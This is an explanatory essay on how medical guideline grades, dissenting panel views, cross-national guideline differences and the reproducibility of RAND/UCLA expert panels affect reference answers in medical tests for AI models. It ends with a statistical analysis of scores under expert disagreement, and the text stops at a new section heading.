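The Task Force does, however, distinguish between a close decision and missing evidence. It first judges how certain it is about the net benefit (benefits minus harms), then how large that benefit is. A C grade means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small. If certainty is low, the Task Force issues an I statement (insufficient evidence), even if the service looks promising.

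Screening for bowel cancer in people over 75 has a C grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*. The Task Force thinks it knows roughly what this screening achieves, and recommends offering it selectively, based on the patient's circumstances and preferences. *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, a list archived in December 2020, includes an I statement on screening children and adolescents aged 10 to 18 for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. The Task Force could not determine whether the benefits of this screening exceed its harms. A doctor may still offer it, but the patient should understand that the balance of benefits and harms is unknown.

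"It depends on the patient" is therefore a good answer to the first question but a misleading one to the second, because knowing more about a particular teenager would not supply the missing studies. The I statement is also ambiguous. It can mean that the evidence is absent, poor or conflicting, and readers have to check the accompanying text to find out which.

The recommendation attached to a grade can also change. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Grade Definitions* explains that a C has always meant a close balance and a small net benefit. But in 1998 the grade came with no recommendation for or against routine use, in 2007 it came with a recommendation against routine use, and since 2012 it has come with a recommendation to offer the service selectively. So a data set that combines C grades from different years could contain three different instructions for the same judgement.

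Dates also matter at present because an old grade may reflect the Task Force's inability to meet rather than a review that found nothing new. AcademyHealth's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that the Task Force issued only five recommendations in 2025, compared with the usual 20 or more. In November 2026, with eight new members, it met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that some members accused health department officials of editing the cervical cancer recommendation. The members were told that the changes were editorial, but they disagreed.

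### Only in research

Some bodies respond to weak evidence by restricting a treatment to studies. *Evidence-Based Medicine and Good Clinical Practice in Research in Pediatric and Adolescent Medicine* notes that GRADE panels may issue "only-in-research" recommendations. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, issues both these and research recommendations. Under an only-in-research recommendation, clinicians should not use the treatment outside a study. A research recommendation identifies a question for researchers and funders to answer.

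In its 2019 guideline on cannabis-based medicines, NICE advises clinicians not to offer cannabidiol, a compound from the cannabis plant, for chronic pain in adults unless the patient is in a clinical trial. For severe treatment-resistant epilepsy, the committee called for more research but made no recommendation for or against prescribing cannabis-based medicines in general. It was concerned that a negative recommendation would hold back research and affect people already benefiting.

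The evidence for cannabidiol was weak for both chronic pain and severe epilepsy, but NICE gave different instructions for each. If a test asked whether to prescribe it for chronic pain, "not outside a trial" would match the guideline, but the same answer would be wrong for severe epilepsy, where NICE left the decision to specialists and their patients.

### Five dissenters on blood pressure

Panel members who lose a vote occasionally publish their reasons. In 2014, a panel of 17 US experts published a guideline on high blood pressure. The US government had originally appointed them to write its eighth national report on the condition. The previous report had set a systolic target (the upper number in a blood pressure reading) below 140 for most patients. The panel raised the target to below 150 for people aged 60 and over and graded this as a strong recommendation, but acknowledged that its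 members were not unanimous.

Five of the 17 panel members explained their objection in a separate article, *Evidence Supporting a Systolic Blood Pressure Goal of Less Than 150 mm Hg in Patients Aged 60 Years or Older: The Minority View* (Wright, Fine and colleagues, 2014). The whole panel accepted that lowering high blood pressure to below 150 helped older people, but members disagreed about whether going below 140 helped further. Two Japanese trials had compared a target below 140 with a higher one and found no significant difference. The majority saw no proven benefit to justify the extra treatment. The minority replied that too few strokes and heart attacks had occurred in the trials to rule out a benefit.

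The dispute was partly about the burden of proof. The majority wanted trial evidence for the lower target, while the minority wanted evidence that relaxing this established target was safe, because deaths from heart disease and stroke had been falling while it was in use. The minority also worried that people in their sixties and seventies at high risk, including many Black patients, might now receive less treatment. They would have kept the target below 140 for people under 80.

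Later trials favoured lower targets. SPRINT (2015) assigned 9,361 people aged 50 and over at raised risk of heart disease to a systolic target below 120 or below 140. Heart attacks, strokes and related events occurred in 1.65% of the lower-target group per year and 2.19% of the other group, and deaths from any cause were about a quarter lower with the lower target. Low blood pressure, fainting and kidney injury were more common in that group. However, SPRINT did not test 140 against 150, and it excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke. The Chinese trial STEP (2021) came closer to the original question by comparing a target of 110 to below 130 with one of 130 to below 150 in 8,511 people aged 60 to 80. Cardiovascular events occurred in 3.5% of the lower-target group and 4.6% of the other group.

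Guideline bodies did not all lower their blood pressure targets at the same time. In January 2017, after SPRINT was published, the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians still recommended a systolic target below 150 mm Hg for most people aged 60 and over. That November, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended a target below 130 for people aged 65 and over living in the community. The American Academy of Family Physicians lowered its target to below 140 in 2022.

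Later evidence supports the minority's answer better, but a model that gave it would have failed a test written in 2014 with "below 150" as the only correct answer. One well-known case does not show that minorities are usually right. But the dissenters had explained in print what evidence was missing, so readers knew which trial results should change their minds. If five Task Force members had dissented in the same way, the Task Force would not have recorded their votes.

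### The carotid question across borders

Disagreement between guideline bodies is easier to see because each publishes its own recommendation. In November 2025, AbuRahma compared four guidelines on asymptomatic carotid stenosis.

| Guideline | Narrowing | Must the patient have a sign of higher stroke risk? | Grade for surgery | Position on stents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society for Vascular Surgery (US) | 70% or more | No | 1B | Too little data to recommend stenting through the groin as first choice |
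| European Society for Vascular Surgery | 60–99% | Yes | IIa, level B | May be an alternative (IIb, level B) |
| German-Austrian | 60–99% | Yes | Recommended, level 1 | May be considered |
| European Stroke Organisation | 60% or more | Yes | Strong, moderate certainty | Weak recommendation against routine use |

The signs of higher risk include a silent stroke on a brain scan, narrowing that has got worse and bleeding inside the deposit. Suppose a fit 72-year-old has 80% narrowing and none of these signs. The US society recommends surgery if no more than 3% of the surgeon's patients have a stroke or die within 30 days of the operation and the patient is expected to live at least another five years. None of the three European recommendations for surgery covers this patient. "Surgery" could therefore be the correct answer in a test based on the American guideline and wrong in one based on a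 European guideline.

Grades are hard to compare across guideline bodies. The European Society for Vascular Surgery grades surgery IIa, its second-highest class, while the European Stroke Organisation calls a similar recommendation strong. *ENGINE*, a European project on hernia guidelines, argues that such competing codes confuse clinicians and patients.

Practice differs at least as much. *Brazilian Angiology and Vascular Surgery Society Guidelines for the treatment of extracranial cerebrovascular disease* reports that people without symptoms account for 70% of carotid procedures in the United States, 60% in Germany and Italy, 15% in Britain, Canada and Australia, and none in Denmark. It attributes the choice of treatment to culture, politics and money as well as technical factors.

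*Medical Management and Revascularization for Asymptomatic Carotid Stenosis* (Brott, Howard and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of CREST-2, two parallel trials meant to supply better evidence on people with at least 70% narrowing of a carotid artery. One trial compared a stent plus intensive medical treatment with medical treatment alone, and the other did the same for surgery. The main outcome was any stroke or death in the first 44 days or, from then until four years, a stroke caused by a blocked vessel on the same side as the narrowed artery.

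| | Stent trial: medicines alone | Stent trial: stent added | Surgery trial: medicines alone | Surgery trial: surgery added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 629 | 616 | 623 | 617 |
| Stroke or death by day 44 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Later strokes on that side, per year | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Main outcome at four years | 6.0% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

Stenting lowered the four-year risk by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.9), so doctors would need to treat about 31 people to prevent one event. Surgery lowered it by 1.6 points, but the interval ran from −1.1 to 4.3, so the true effect could be a worthwhile benefit or a small harm. Neither trial compared stents with surgery.

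The stenting result is also fragile. Three more events in the stent group, or four fewer in the group on medicines alone, would have removed its statistical significance. About one in six patients assigned to medicines alone later had a procedure anyway. Only certified, experienced operators took part, and the trial did not include stents placed through a cut above the collarbone, which came into common use too late. Disabling strokes were rare in every group.

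Within weeks, the US society responded that CREST-2 did not change the standard of care. AbuRahma, Schermerhorn and Calligaro (2025), in *Commentary by the Society for Vascular Surgery*, point out that the trial accepted about half of the stent specialists who applied but 90% of the surgeons, and excluded patients whose arteries were difficult to reach with a stent. Less experienced doctors treating less carefully chosen patients might do worse, which is a good reason not to extend the result to every hospital.

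Some of their other arguments are weaker. They cite large registries in which surgery and the collarbone route did better than stenting through the groin, but doctors chose each patient's treatment there, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also object that six late strokes in the surgery group were unrelated to the operation. Discounting all six would not have made surgery's benefit statistically significant, because Brott and colleagues calculated that this would have required removing at least seven events from that group. AbuRahma was also the lead author of the 2022 guideline that the commentary defends.

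The recommendations had changed little by late 2026. In March the Society for Vascular Surgery still argued that the CREST-2 trial should inform clinical judgement without replacing it. *Treatment of carotid stenosis*, a review from June, still treated the European Stroke Organisation's 2021 guideline as current. In October Sobreira and Lujan warned that reading the trial as a simple case for stents "may be overly simplistic". Just before the trial's results appeared, *An international, expert-based, multispecialty Delphi consensus document on stroke risk stratification* (2025) had concluded that selected patients without symptoms may benefit from a procedure, especially those with high-risk features. The main guidelines predate the CREST-2 figures, so a reference answer for this question should name the guideline it follows and give those figures separately.

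### How reliably panels use the labels

A GRADE rating is still a judgement, and two assessors may judge the same studies differently. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The GRADE Approach Is Reproducible in Assessing the Quality of Evidence of Quantitative Evidence Syntheses*. Without GRADE, the assessors' reliability was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With GRADE it rose to about 0.7, and averaging several people's ratings raised it further. The assessors were GRADE experts and students of research methods, so an ordinary guideline panel might be less consistent.

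Panels also often make strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014) found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations in World Health Organization guidelines rested on evidence of low or very low certainty (*World Health Organization Recommendations Are Often Strong Based on Low Confidence in Effect Estimates*). Brito and colleagues (2013) found nearly the same proportion, 121 of 206, in guidelines from the Endocrine Society, a US-based association of hormone specialists.

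GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in a few situations, such as when a treatment might save someone who would otherwise die, or when the benefit is doubtful and the harm is certain. Only 35 of the Endocrine Society's 121 strong recommendations on weak evidence fitted one of these situations. Others were statements of good practice that hardly anyone would dispute and that perhaps needed no grade. Test writers should copy the certainty rating alongside the strength, because "strong" often doesn't mean "well proven".

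The table below shows what a test writer can learn from each format when the full published document is available. A data set that includes only the grade omits most of this information, including the date.

| Format | Evidence quality | Benefit against harm | Vote split | Reasons for dissent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE recommendation | Yes, four levels | Yes | Only if the panel publishes it | Rarely | Yes |
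| German consensus label | Rated separately | In the recommendation | As a range | No | Yes |
| Task Force C grade | At least moderate | Yes, small net benefit | No | No | Yes, and the definition depends on it |
| Task Force I statement | Low | Cannot be determined | No | No | Yes |
| NICE research-only recommendation | In the evidence review | In the committee's explanation | Not usually | Not usually | Yes |
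| Published minority view | As the dissenters see it | As the dissenters see it | Often | Yes | Yes, sometimes later than the guideline |
| RAND/UCLA "uncertain" label | No | Only roughly | Only if the ratings are published | No | Yes |

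## Whether a second panel reaches the same result

A test writer who copies an "uncertain" rating into a reference answer is relying on the judgment of about nine people on one occasion. Another panel with the same evidence might have rated the treatment appropriate, and a model that recommended it would then pass instead of failing. Researchers have checked how often panels reach different ratings, mostly by giving the same scenarios to several panels.

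### Three panels for each operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the RAND/UCLA method with three parallel panels for each of two procedures, hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart through bypass surgery or by widening an artery from the inside). Medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew nine at random for each panel while keeping the mix of specialties the same. Each coronary panel had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who widen arteries, one other cardiologist and two primary care doctors. Differences between the panels' results should therefore come from the individuals and their discussions.

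The researchers compared the panels on two yes-or-no questions. To detect overuse, they asked whether the procedure was inappropriate in each scenario. To detect underuse, they asked whether it was necessary, but only for the coronary procedures.

| Question | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary procedure inappropriate? | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary procedure necessary? | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
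| Hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Fitch and colleagues judged reliability to be good for the coronary ratings and "less than adequate" for hysterectomy, which they tentatively attribute to weaker evidence. But the two kappas for overuse are almost identical. If the percentages and kappas cover the same scenarios, chance would have produced about 90% agreement on the coronary question and about 54% on hysterectomy. The coronary panels seldom called anything inappropriate, so they had few opportunities to disagree. Better evidence may well make panels more reliable, but the overuse figures support this less than the raw percentages suggest.

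Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so the strictest panel would flag about twice as many operations as the most lenient. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%.

### Whether "uncertain" survives

These results don't show whether the panels agreed about which scenarios were uncertain. The overuse question groups "uncertain" with "appropriate" as "not inappropriate", so a scenario with a median of 5 on one panel and 9 on another counts as agreement. The underuse question groups "uncertain" with "inappropriate" as "not necessary".

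Two panels can agree well on such questions and still disagree about most of the uncertain scenarios. The invented panels used earlier to explain kappa agreed in 92 of 100 scenarios on whether a treatment was inappropriate, with a kappa of 0.56. Here are the same panels' ratings with "not inappropriate" split into its two parts.

| | Panel B: inappropriate | Panel B: uncertain | Panel B: appropriate | Total |
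|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: inappropriate | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Panel A: uncertain | 4 | 11 | 15 | 30 |
| Panel A: appropriate | 0 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

Each panel rated 30 scenarios uncertain, but only 11 of these were the same. The panels agreed on whether a scenario was uncertain in 62 cases: 11 that both rated uncertain and 51 that neither did. Agreement on 58 would be expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.10.

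An uncertain rating is hard to reproduce, even if every panel does its job perfectly, because it depends on which experts happen to be on the panel. Suppose that 40% of all experts would rate an operation 1 to 3, 20% would rate it 4 to 6 and 40% would rate it 7 to 9. The profession is split, but a panel of nine experts, picked at random and voting independently, would rate the operation uncertain only about 71% of the time under the classic rule. The other 29% divides equally between appropriate and inappropriate, and two such panels would reach the same category only about 55% of the time. If instead 80% of experts would rate the operation 7 to 9, with 10% in each of the other two bands, a panel would call it appropriate about 94% of the time. Real panellists influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide.

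Washington and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the uncertain category. For the same two procedures, they compared three panels that met in person with one that worked entirely by mail. Kappa for overuse was 0.57 for the coronary procedures and 0.70 for hysterectomy, and kappa for coronary underuse was 0.76. No coronary case was rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate or necessary by the other. For hysterectomy, 3 of 636 cases (0.5%) were rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate by the other. Nearly all the disagreement about overuse was therefore between "inappropriate" and "uncertain". The figures do not include how many cases were rated uncertain by both methods.

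*Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* reports agreement on "uncertain" scenarios separately. It compares a physician group's ratings of 68 scenarios with those of the official panel for the US criteria. The group's rating matched the panel's in 34 of 36 appropriate scenarios (94%), 16 of 22 uncertain ones (73%) and 7 of 10 inappropriate ones (70%). It is encouraging that agreement was about as high for "uncertain" as for "inappropriate", but with only 22 uncertain scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 87%.

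The members' individual ratings also varied a lot, which the group's rating does not show. Members did not agree on 16 of the 36 appropriate scenarios and 7 of the 10 inappropriate ones. The researchers compared each physician with the official panel using weighted kappa, which counts small differences in rating as less serious than large ones. The values ranged from 0.05, hardly better than chance, to 0.76. A single clinician writing reference answers could be at either end of that range.

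A second panel is a weaker check if it knows what the first one decided. In *Developing criteria for Cesarean Section using the RAND appropriateness method*, two panels considered 276 scenarios, but the researchers gave the second panel the first panel's median scores, so any agreement could partly reflect deference. How often the first panel rated scenarios uncertain depended on the clinical problem. It gave that rating to 3 of 18 scenarios about women who had already had a caesarean and 9 of 15 about acute fetal distress.

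### Counting scenarios or counting patients

Tobacman, Scott and colleagues (1999), in *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, had three panels rate 2,894 scenarios. One panel had only ophthalmologists (eye specialists), and the other two mixed several specialties. One of the mixed panels met, while the other worked by mail. The team then matched the records of 1,020 operations to the scenarios.

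| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed panel that met | Mixed panel by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations rated appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Operations rated uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Operations rated inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Scenarios rated inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

Weighted kappa across all three panels was 0.53 for the scenarios. The ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met rated similar shares of the 1,020 operations as uncertain, at 8% (about 82) and 7% (about 71). The table would look the same even if no operation appeared in both groups, so the similar percentages don't establish that the two panels reproduced each other's uncertain ratings.

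The 1,020 operations matched only 259 of the 2,894 scenarios. Calculating agreement across scenarios gives equal weight to all of them, including the 2,635 that described nobody in the sample, while calculating it across patients weights each scenario by the number of patients it described.

Agreement between two panels can be very different when counted by patient rather than by scenario. Suppose the panels disagree on 20 of 100 scenarios, so they agree on 80% of scenarios. If 900 of 1,000 patients fit ten common scenarios on which the panels agree, and the other 100 patients are spread evenly over the remaining 90 scenarios, the panels disagree on only about 22 patients and agree on nearly 98%. Agreement can also be lower when counted by patient. If the panels disagree on only one scenario, they agree on 99% of scenarios, but if 200 of the 1,000 patients fit that scenario, they agree on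 only 80% of patients.

In the cataract study, the mixed panel that met called 6.6% of scenarios inappropriate but only 1.9% of operations, because surgeons seldom operated on patients who fit those scenarios. Tobacman and colleagues warn that this panel and the ophthalmologists may appear to agree only because there was little overuse to find. Agreement across scenarios is the relevant figure for a test that draws its questions evenly from a list of scenarios, since such a test will contain a larger share of unusual patients than a clinic sees. If the test is built from patient records, agreement weighted by patients is more relevant.

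### Asking the same panel again

*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 37 methodological studies of the RAND/UCLA method in surgery. Panellists who rated the same scenarios again mostly repeated their ratings, with kappa ranging from 0.64 to 0.81 for hip and knee replacement, coronary bypass surgery and carotid endarterectomy. Between separate panels, kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 for bypass surgery and hysterectomy.

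Few researchers seem to have repeated a panel since 2015. The clearest example is *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* (Herman, Whitley and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether information about preferences and costs would change ratings. In 2015, one panel had rated two hands-on treatments, spinal manipulation and mobilisation, for chronic low back pain, and another had rated them for chronic neck pain. The same panellists rated them again almost three years later, and their old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.97.

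That figure exaggerates the panellists' reliability, because each of them had the old ratings to hand and could leave them unchanged. At home, only two of the nine back-pain panellists and four of the eleven neck-pain panellists changed any ratings. Herman and colleagues cite an older study in which panellists probably redid their ratings from scratch after six to eight months, with correlations ranging from 0.75 to 0.96. A correlation also doesn't reflect a uniform shift, so it would still be 1 if everyone had lowered every rating by one point.

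The number of uncertain ratings was also stable, but more of them reflected agreement among the panellists. For back-pain patients who had not yet tried other conservative care, the panel rated manipulation uncertain in 318 of 450 scenarios in 2015 and in 314 after the new meeting. The number of scenarios in which the panel formally agreed on a middle rating rose from 23 to 118. One panellist, who tended to give high ratings, missed the meeting, but the increase in agreement remained after the researchers accounted for this. A data set that stored only the label would show almost no change, although the panel now agreed much more often that the decision was close.

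Another approach is to predict the result of a repeat from a single panel's ratings. Fitch and colleagues describe Dutch software that estimates how likely a repeat of the rating process would be to find each treatment for an enlarged prostate appropriate. For one type of patient, a man of 70 or over with severe symptoms, the estimates were 96% for surgery and 98% for a drug that relaxes the muscle around the prostate. The software looks for a pattern across all the panel's ratings, which smooths out odd results in individual scenarios, but it cannot account for a second panel whose members have different views.

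### Ratings that contradict each other

A panellist who rates hundreds of scenarios may, for no clinical reason, rate treatment lower for a sicker patient than for a healthier one. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings* (Hodgson, Brierley and colleagues, 2005) counted these inconsistencies by pairing rectal cancer scenarios that differed in a single feature, such as tumour stage. Nine cancer doctors and surgeons had rated chemotherapy with radiation before and after surgery.

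The panel's final ratings contradicted clinical logic in 1.19% of pairs for treatment before surgery and 0.77% for treatment after it. Most of these errors were too small to matter, and only 0.43% and 0.11% of pairs, respectively, ended up in illogical categories. Individual panellists were less consistent, with final error rates ranging from 0.43% to 5.17% for treatment before surgery. Taking the median limits the effect of one member's errors, which is a good reason to prefer a panel's answer to one expert's.

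The layout of the rating form also affected the ratings. In the second round, panellists made no illogical ratings when both scenarios of a pair were on the same page. Someone who collects expert answers for a test could likewise show similar cases side by side.

McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist consistency in the assessment of medical appropriateness*, instead checked whether a panel's preferences were consistent with each other. A Dutch panel of six heart surgeons and six cardiologists compared three options in pairs: bypass surgery, angioplasty (widening the artery with a balloon) and medicines alone. If the panel prefers bypass to medicines and medicines to angioplasty, it should prefer bypass to angioplasty. In the final round it broke this kind of rule in 14 of 1,084 scenarios (1.3%), each time by rating bypass and angioplasty as equal. All 14 involved a difficult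 type of artery narrowing for which treatment was changing quickly.

A further 17.2% of scenarios looked inconsistent in a weaker sense. The panel might rate angioplasty about equal to medicines, and bypass about equal to angioplasty, but prefer bypass to medicines. That may be reasonable. The "uncertain" category, used when two options are rated about equal, can include slight preferences, and two slight preferences can add up to a clear one.

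Some teams correct contradictions after the vote. In 1996, a Spanish coronary panel met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 scenarios. Fitch and colleagues report that these were generally borderline cases, in which a slight change in one or two panellists' ratings could have changed the category. Almost all the panel's changes moved scenarios up a category, from inappropriate to uncertain or from uncertain to appropriate. This made the list more logical, but some final categories reflect a correction rather than the original vote.

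### What changes a panel's ratings

Panellists' specialties strongly influence their ratings. Doctors tend to favour the procedures they perform, and Fitch and colleagues report that primary care doctors give the lowest average ratings on mixed panels. Single-discipline panels also rate more scenarios appropriate than mixed panels do. Similarly, in the cataract study, the ophthalmologists called far fewer scenarios inappropriate than either mixed panel did.

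This doesn't show which group is right. Surgeons may overvalue an operation they perform and are paid for, but they also see its results more often than family doctors do. A test writer should at least record who sat on the panel, because replacing ophthalmologists with a mixed group could change the reference answer even if the evidence stayed the same.

Physicians' ratings also vary with where they work. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed physicians about the use of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. The physicians agreed with an expert panel on most scenarios, but those who worked in New York or for health maintenance organisations, a type of US insurer that also provides care, rated the examination lower than others did. Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*,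 warn that judging care in one country by another's criteria may mislead. The transatlantic split over carotid surgery seems to support this warning.

Discussion reduces differences in ratings but does not eliminate them. Park, Fink and Brook convened three panels to rate six procedures. With one unusual procedure excluded, the panels agreed on only 42% to 56% of scenarios after meeting and disagreed on 11% to 29%. The rest met the definition of neither agreement nor disagreement.

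The Dutch heart panel's two rounds show which ratings change with discussion. The table gives how many scenarios stayed in their first-round category in the second round, six weeks later. McDonnell and colleagues call the uncertain category "equivocal".

| Comparison | Appropriate, or bypass preferred | Equivocal | Inappropriate, or angioplasty preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty against medicines | 175 of 176 | 215 of 306 | 575 of 602 |
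| Bypass against medicines | 336 of 339 | 278 of 372 | 354 of 373 |
| Bypass against angioplasty | 261 of 270 | 405 of 481 | 327 of 333 |

Across the three comparisons, 261 of 1,159 equivocal ratings (23%) moved to a definite category, split roughly equally between appropriate and inappropriate. Definite ratings almost never moved, and no scenario went from appropriate to inappropriate or the reverse. Most ratings that moved did so because the median changed. In the comparison of angioplasty with medicines, 91 scenarios left the equivocal category, only seven of them solely because a disagreement had disappeared.

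An "uncertain" rating collected without a discussion is therefore more provisional than an "appropriate" one. Some of the changes between rounds corrected mistakes. One panellist moved 236 ratings from one end of the scale to the other, which McDonnell and colleagues attribute mainly to errors or redefined terms. Another panellist moved no closer to the group after the meeting, with ratings that differed from the group's median by about two points on average in both rounds.

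The value of meeting in person is less clear. The cataract panel that worked by mail rated 26% of operations uncertain, against 7% for the mixed panel that met. That could be because its members had no chance to clear up misunderstandings, or because they were different people. Washington and colleagues' design separates these explanations better because it shows how much panels differ when all of them meet. For these two procedures, their mail panel differed from the in-person panels about as much as those panels differed from each other, so leaving out the meeting had no more effect than choosing new panellists.

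Panel ratings also depend on the evidence panels receive, but only partly. In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005), 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals in England formed 16 groups and rated four mental health treatments. The researchers varied the group design and case details. A companion analysis found that group ratings matched published research for only 51% of 192 scenarios. Groups were more likely to match the research if they had received a literature review, but also if the research supported what clinicians already believed. Two panels with the same prior beliefs could therefore give the same ratings even if both ignored a trial.

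Finally, a rating depends on the assumed skill of whoever does the procedure. In *Influence of projected complication rates on estimated appropriate use rates*, Brook, Kamberg and colleagues had a panel rate carotid endarterectomy under several rates of stroke and death around the operation. They then applied the ratings to 1,160 patients from 12 academic hospitals. A test question about the operation should therefore state the complication rate, so that experts do not each assume a different one.

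### Comparing ratings with later evidence

Carotid endarterectomy is an unusually good test of whether a panel was right. When a panel rated the operation in 1984, only one randomised trial existed, and Fitch and colleagues count six more over the next 14 years. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the old ratings with the new results. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted no ratings.

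This is good evidence that experts can extrapolate sensibly from thin data. However, the trials did not settle the ratings that applied to the other 70% or so of operations. Trial investigators tend to choose patients for whom a clear answer seems possible, so the untested ratings may be the harder ones. An uncertain rating is also hard to confirm or refute. A later trial could find a clear benefit, and so answer the clinical question, without showing that the panel was wrong to be unsure in 1984.

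Fitch and colleagues describe a study of heart patients whom a panel's criteria classed as needing revascularisation. Those who had the procedure were less likely to die than those who did not, after adjustment for other differences, and reported less chest pain. But doctors chose whom to treat, and they may have been less willing to operate on frail patients in ways the adjustment did not account for.

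Mohareb, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Validation of the Appropriate Use Criteria for Coronary Angiography*, compared the 2012 US criteria with the angiography results of 48,336 patients in Ontario with suspected stable heart disease. The uncertain category contained 31.0% of these examinations. Doctors found a seriously narrowed artery in 52.9% of patients whose examination was rated appropriate. But a substantial proportion of patients in the uncertain and inappropriate categories had one too, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Appropriate use criteria for angiography may frequently miss obstructive coronary artery disease* points out. A model that treated "inappropriate" as meaning "no seriously narrowed artery" would therefore misinterpret the criteria. The study tests only part of what the panel judged, because finding a narrowed artery is different from helping the patient.

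Lawson and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable and valid enough to measure overuse and underuse of the procedures studied, but the evidence for this is uneven. The only studies they found of whether following the ratings leads to better outcomes were of heart procedures. For several other procedures, including hysterectomy and colonoscopy, the evidence of validity is that the ratings matched guidelines or other evidence-based approaches, which may rely on the same studies and assumptions. The review reports kappas from 0.52 to 0.83 for separate panels, and those two figures are also the coronary results from the 1998 experiment by Shekelle, who co-wrote the review. It therefore seems to add little independent evidence on whether a new panel would agree.

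### Groups of patients and single patients

Supporters of the method can fairly argue that medicine accepts similar reliability elsewhere. Cardiologists use coronary angiograms every day, yet one estimate puts kappa for doctors interpreting them at 0.53, about the same as for the panels' overuse ratings. Shekelle and colleagues still concluded in 1998 that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

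These positions are compatible because comparing hospitals and treating a patient place different demands on a rating. If researchers apply a strict panel's criteria to two hospitals, they will flag more operations at both, but the comparison may still be fair. Random errors in rating individual scenarios will also partly cancel out over thousands of patients. Estimates of the absolute level of overuse or underuse are less trustworthy. When two British panels separately rated coronary angiography for 9,356 people with recent chest pain, one panel's ratings implied that 57% of the patients who should have had the examination had missed it, and the other's implied 71%.

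A panel's errors don't average out for an individual patient. From the coronary and hysterectomy data, Shekelle's team later estimated that a panel's criteria would correctly identify 94% of cases of coronary underuse but only 68% of cases of overuse. They would wrongly flag about 1% of appropriate operations as overuse. So a doctor has good reason to reconsider an operation that a panel calls inappropriate, but less reason to feel reassured when the panel doesn't call it inappropriate.

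A test question with one reference answer resembles the single-patient case, because the model passes or fails on one panel's verdict. A long test averages out some of the random variation in individual ratings, but not the effects of the panel's general strictness or mix of specialties if the same nine people provide every reference answer.

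## What a single correct answer does to test scores when experts split

Suppose a specialist takes a test whose reference answers are the majority votes of other specialists. When a question divides the profession, the specialist will often lose marks for an opinion that many colleagues share. A low score may then depend more on which questions were asked than on the specialist's ability, and the same is true of an AI model's score.

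### The expert as a biased coin

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, put numbers on this problem. They assume that the reference answer is the majority answer. If a proportion p of experts chose it, another expert with similar training has probability p of choosing it too, so each question is like the toss of a biased coin. For a test of N questions that all have the same p, with independent answers:

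expected accuracy = p

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

P(at least r correct) = sum, for k from r to N, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of N.

On 100 questions with p = 0.6, an expert should score about 60. The chance of scoring 80 or more is roughly 1 in 60,000, compared with more than 99% when p = 0.9. A specialist who scores 62% on a test with p = 0.6 may therefore be as good as one who scores 91% on a test with p = 0.9.

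Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions matches the reference answer half the time, however the experts split. With p = 0.6, the expert is expected to score only 10 percentage points higher than the guesser. The guesser would equal or beat the expert about 9% of the time on a test of 100 questions, and about 41% of the time on a test of 10. With p = 0.5, both should score 50%, and a longer test would not separate them. If each question has four options, guessing earns only 25%, so the expert stays ahead unless support for the leading answer is close to 25%.

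Elangovan and colleagues conclude that when p is 0.6, expected accuracy is 60% for both people and models. That is true only of a model that behaves like one more expert picked at random. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would answer yes to a question, and the reference answer is the majority vote of five of them. The majority will be yes about 68% of the time, so a model that always gives the more popular answer scores about 68%, while a single radiologist scores about 54%. The model scores higher because it predicts what most radiologists would say, even if it has no more information about the patient than they do.

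### Five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays

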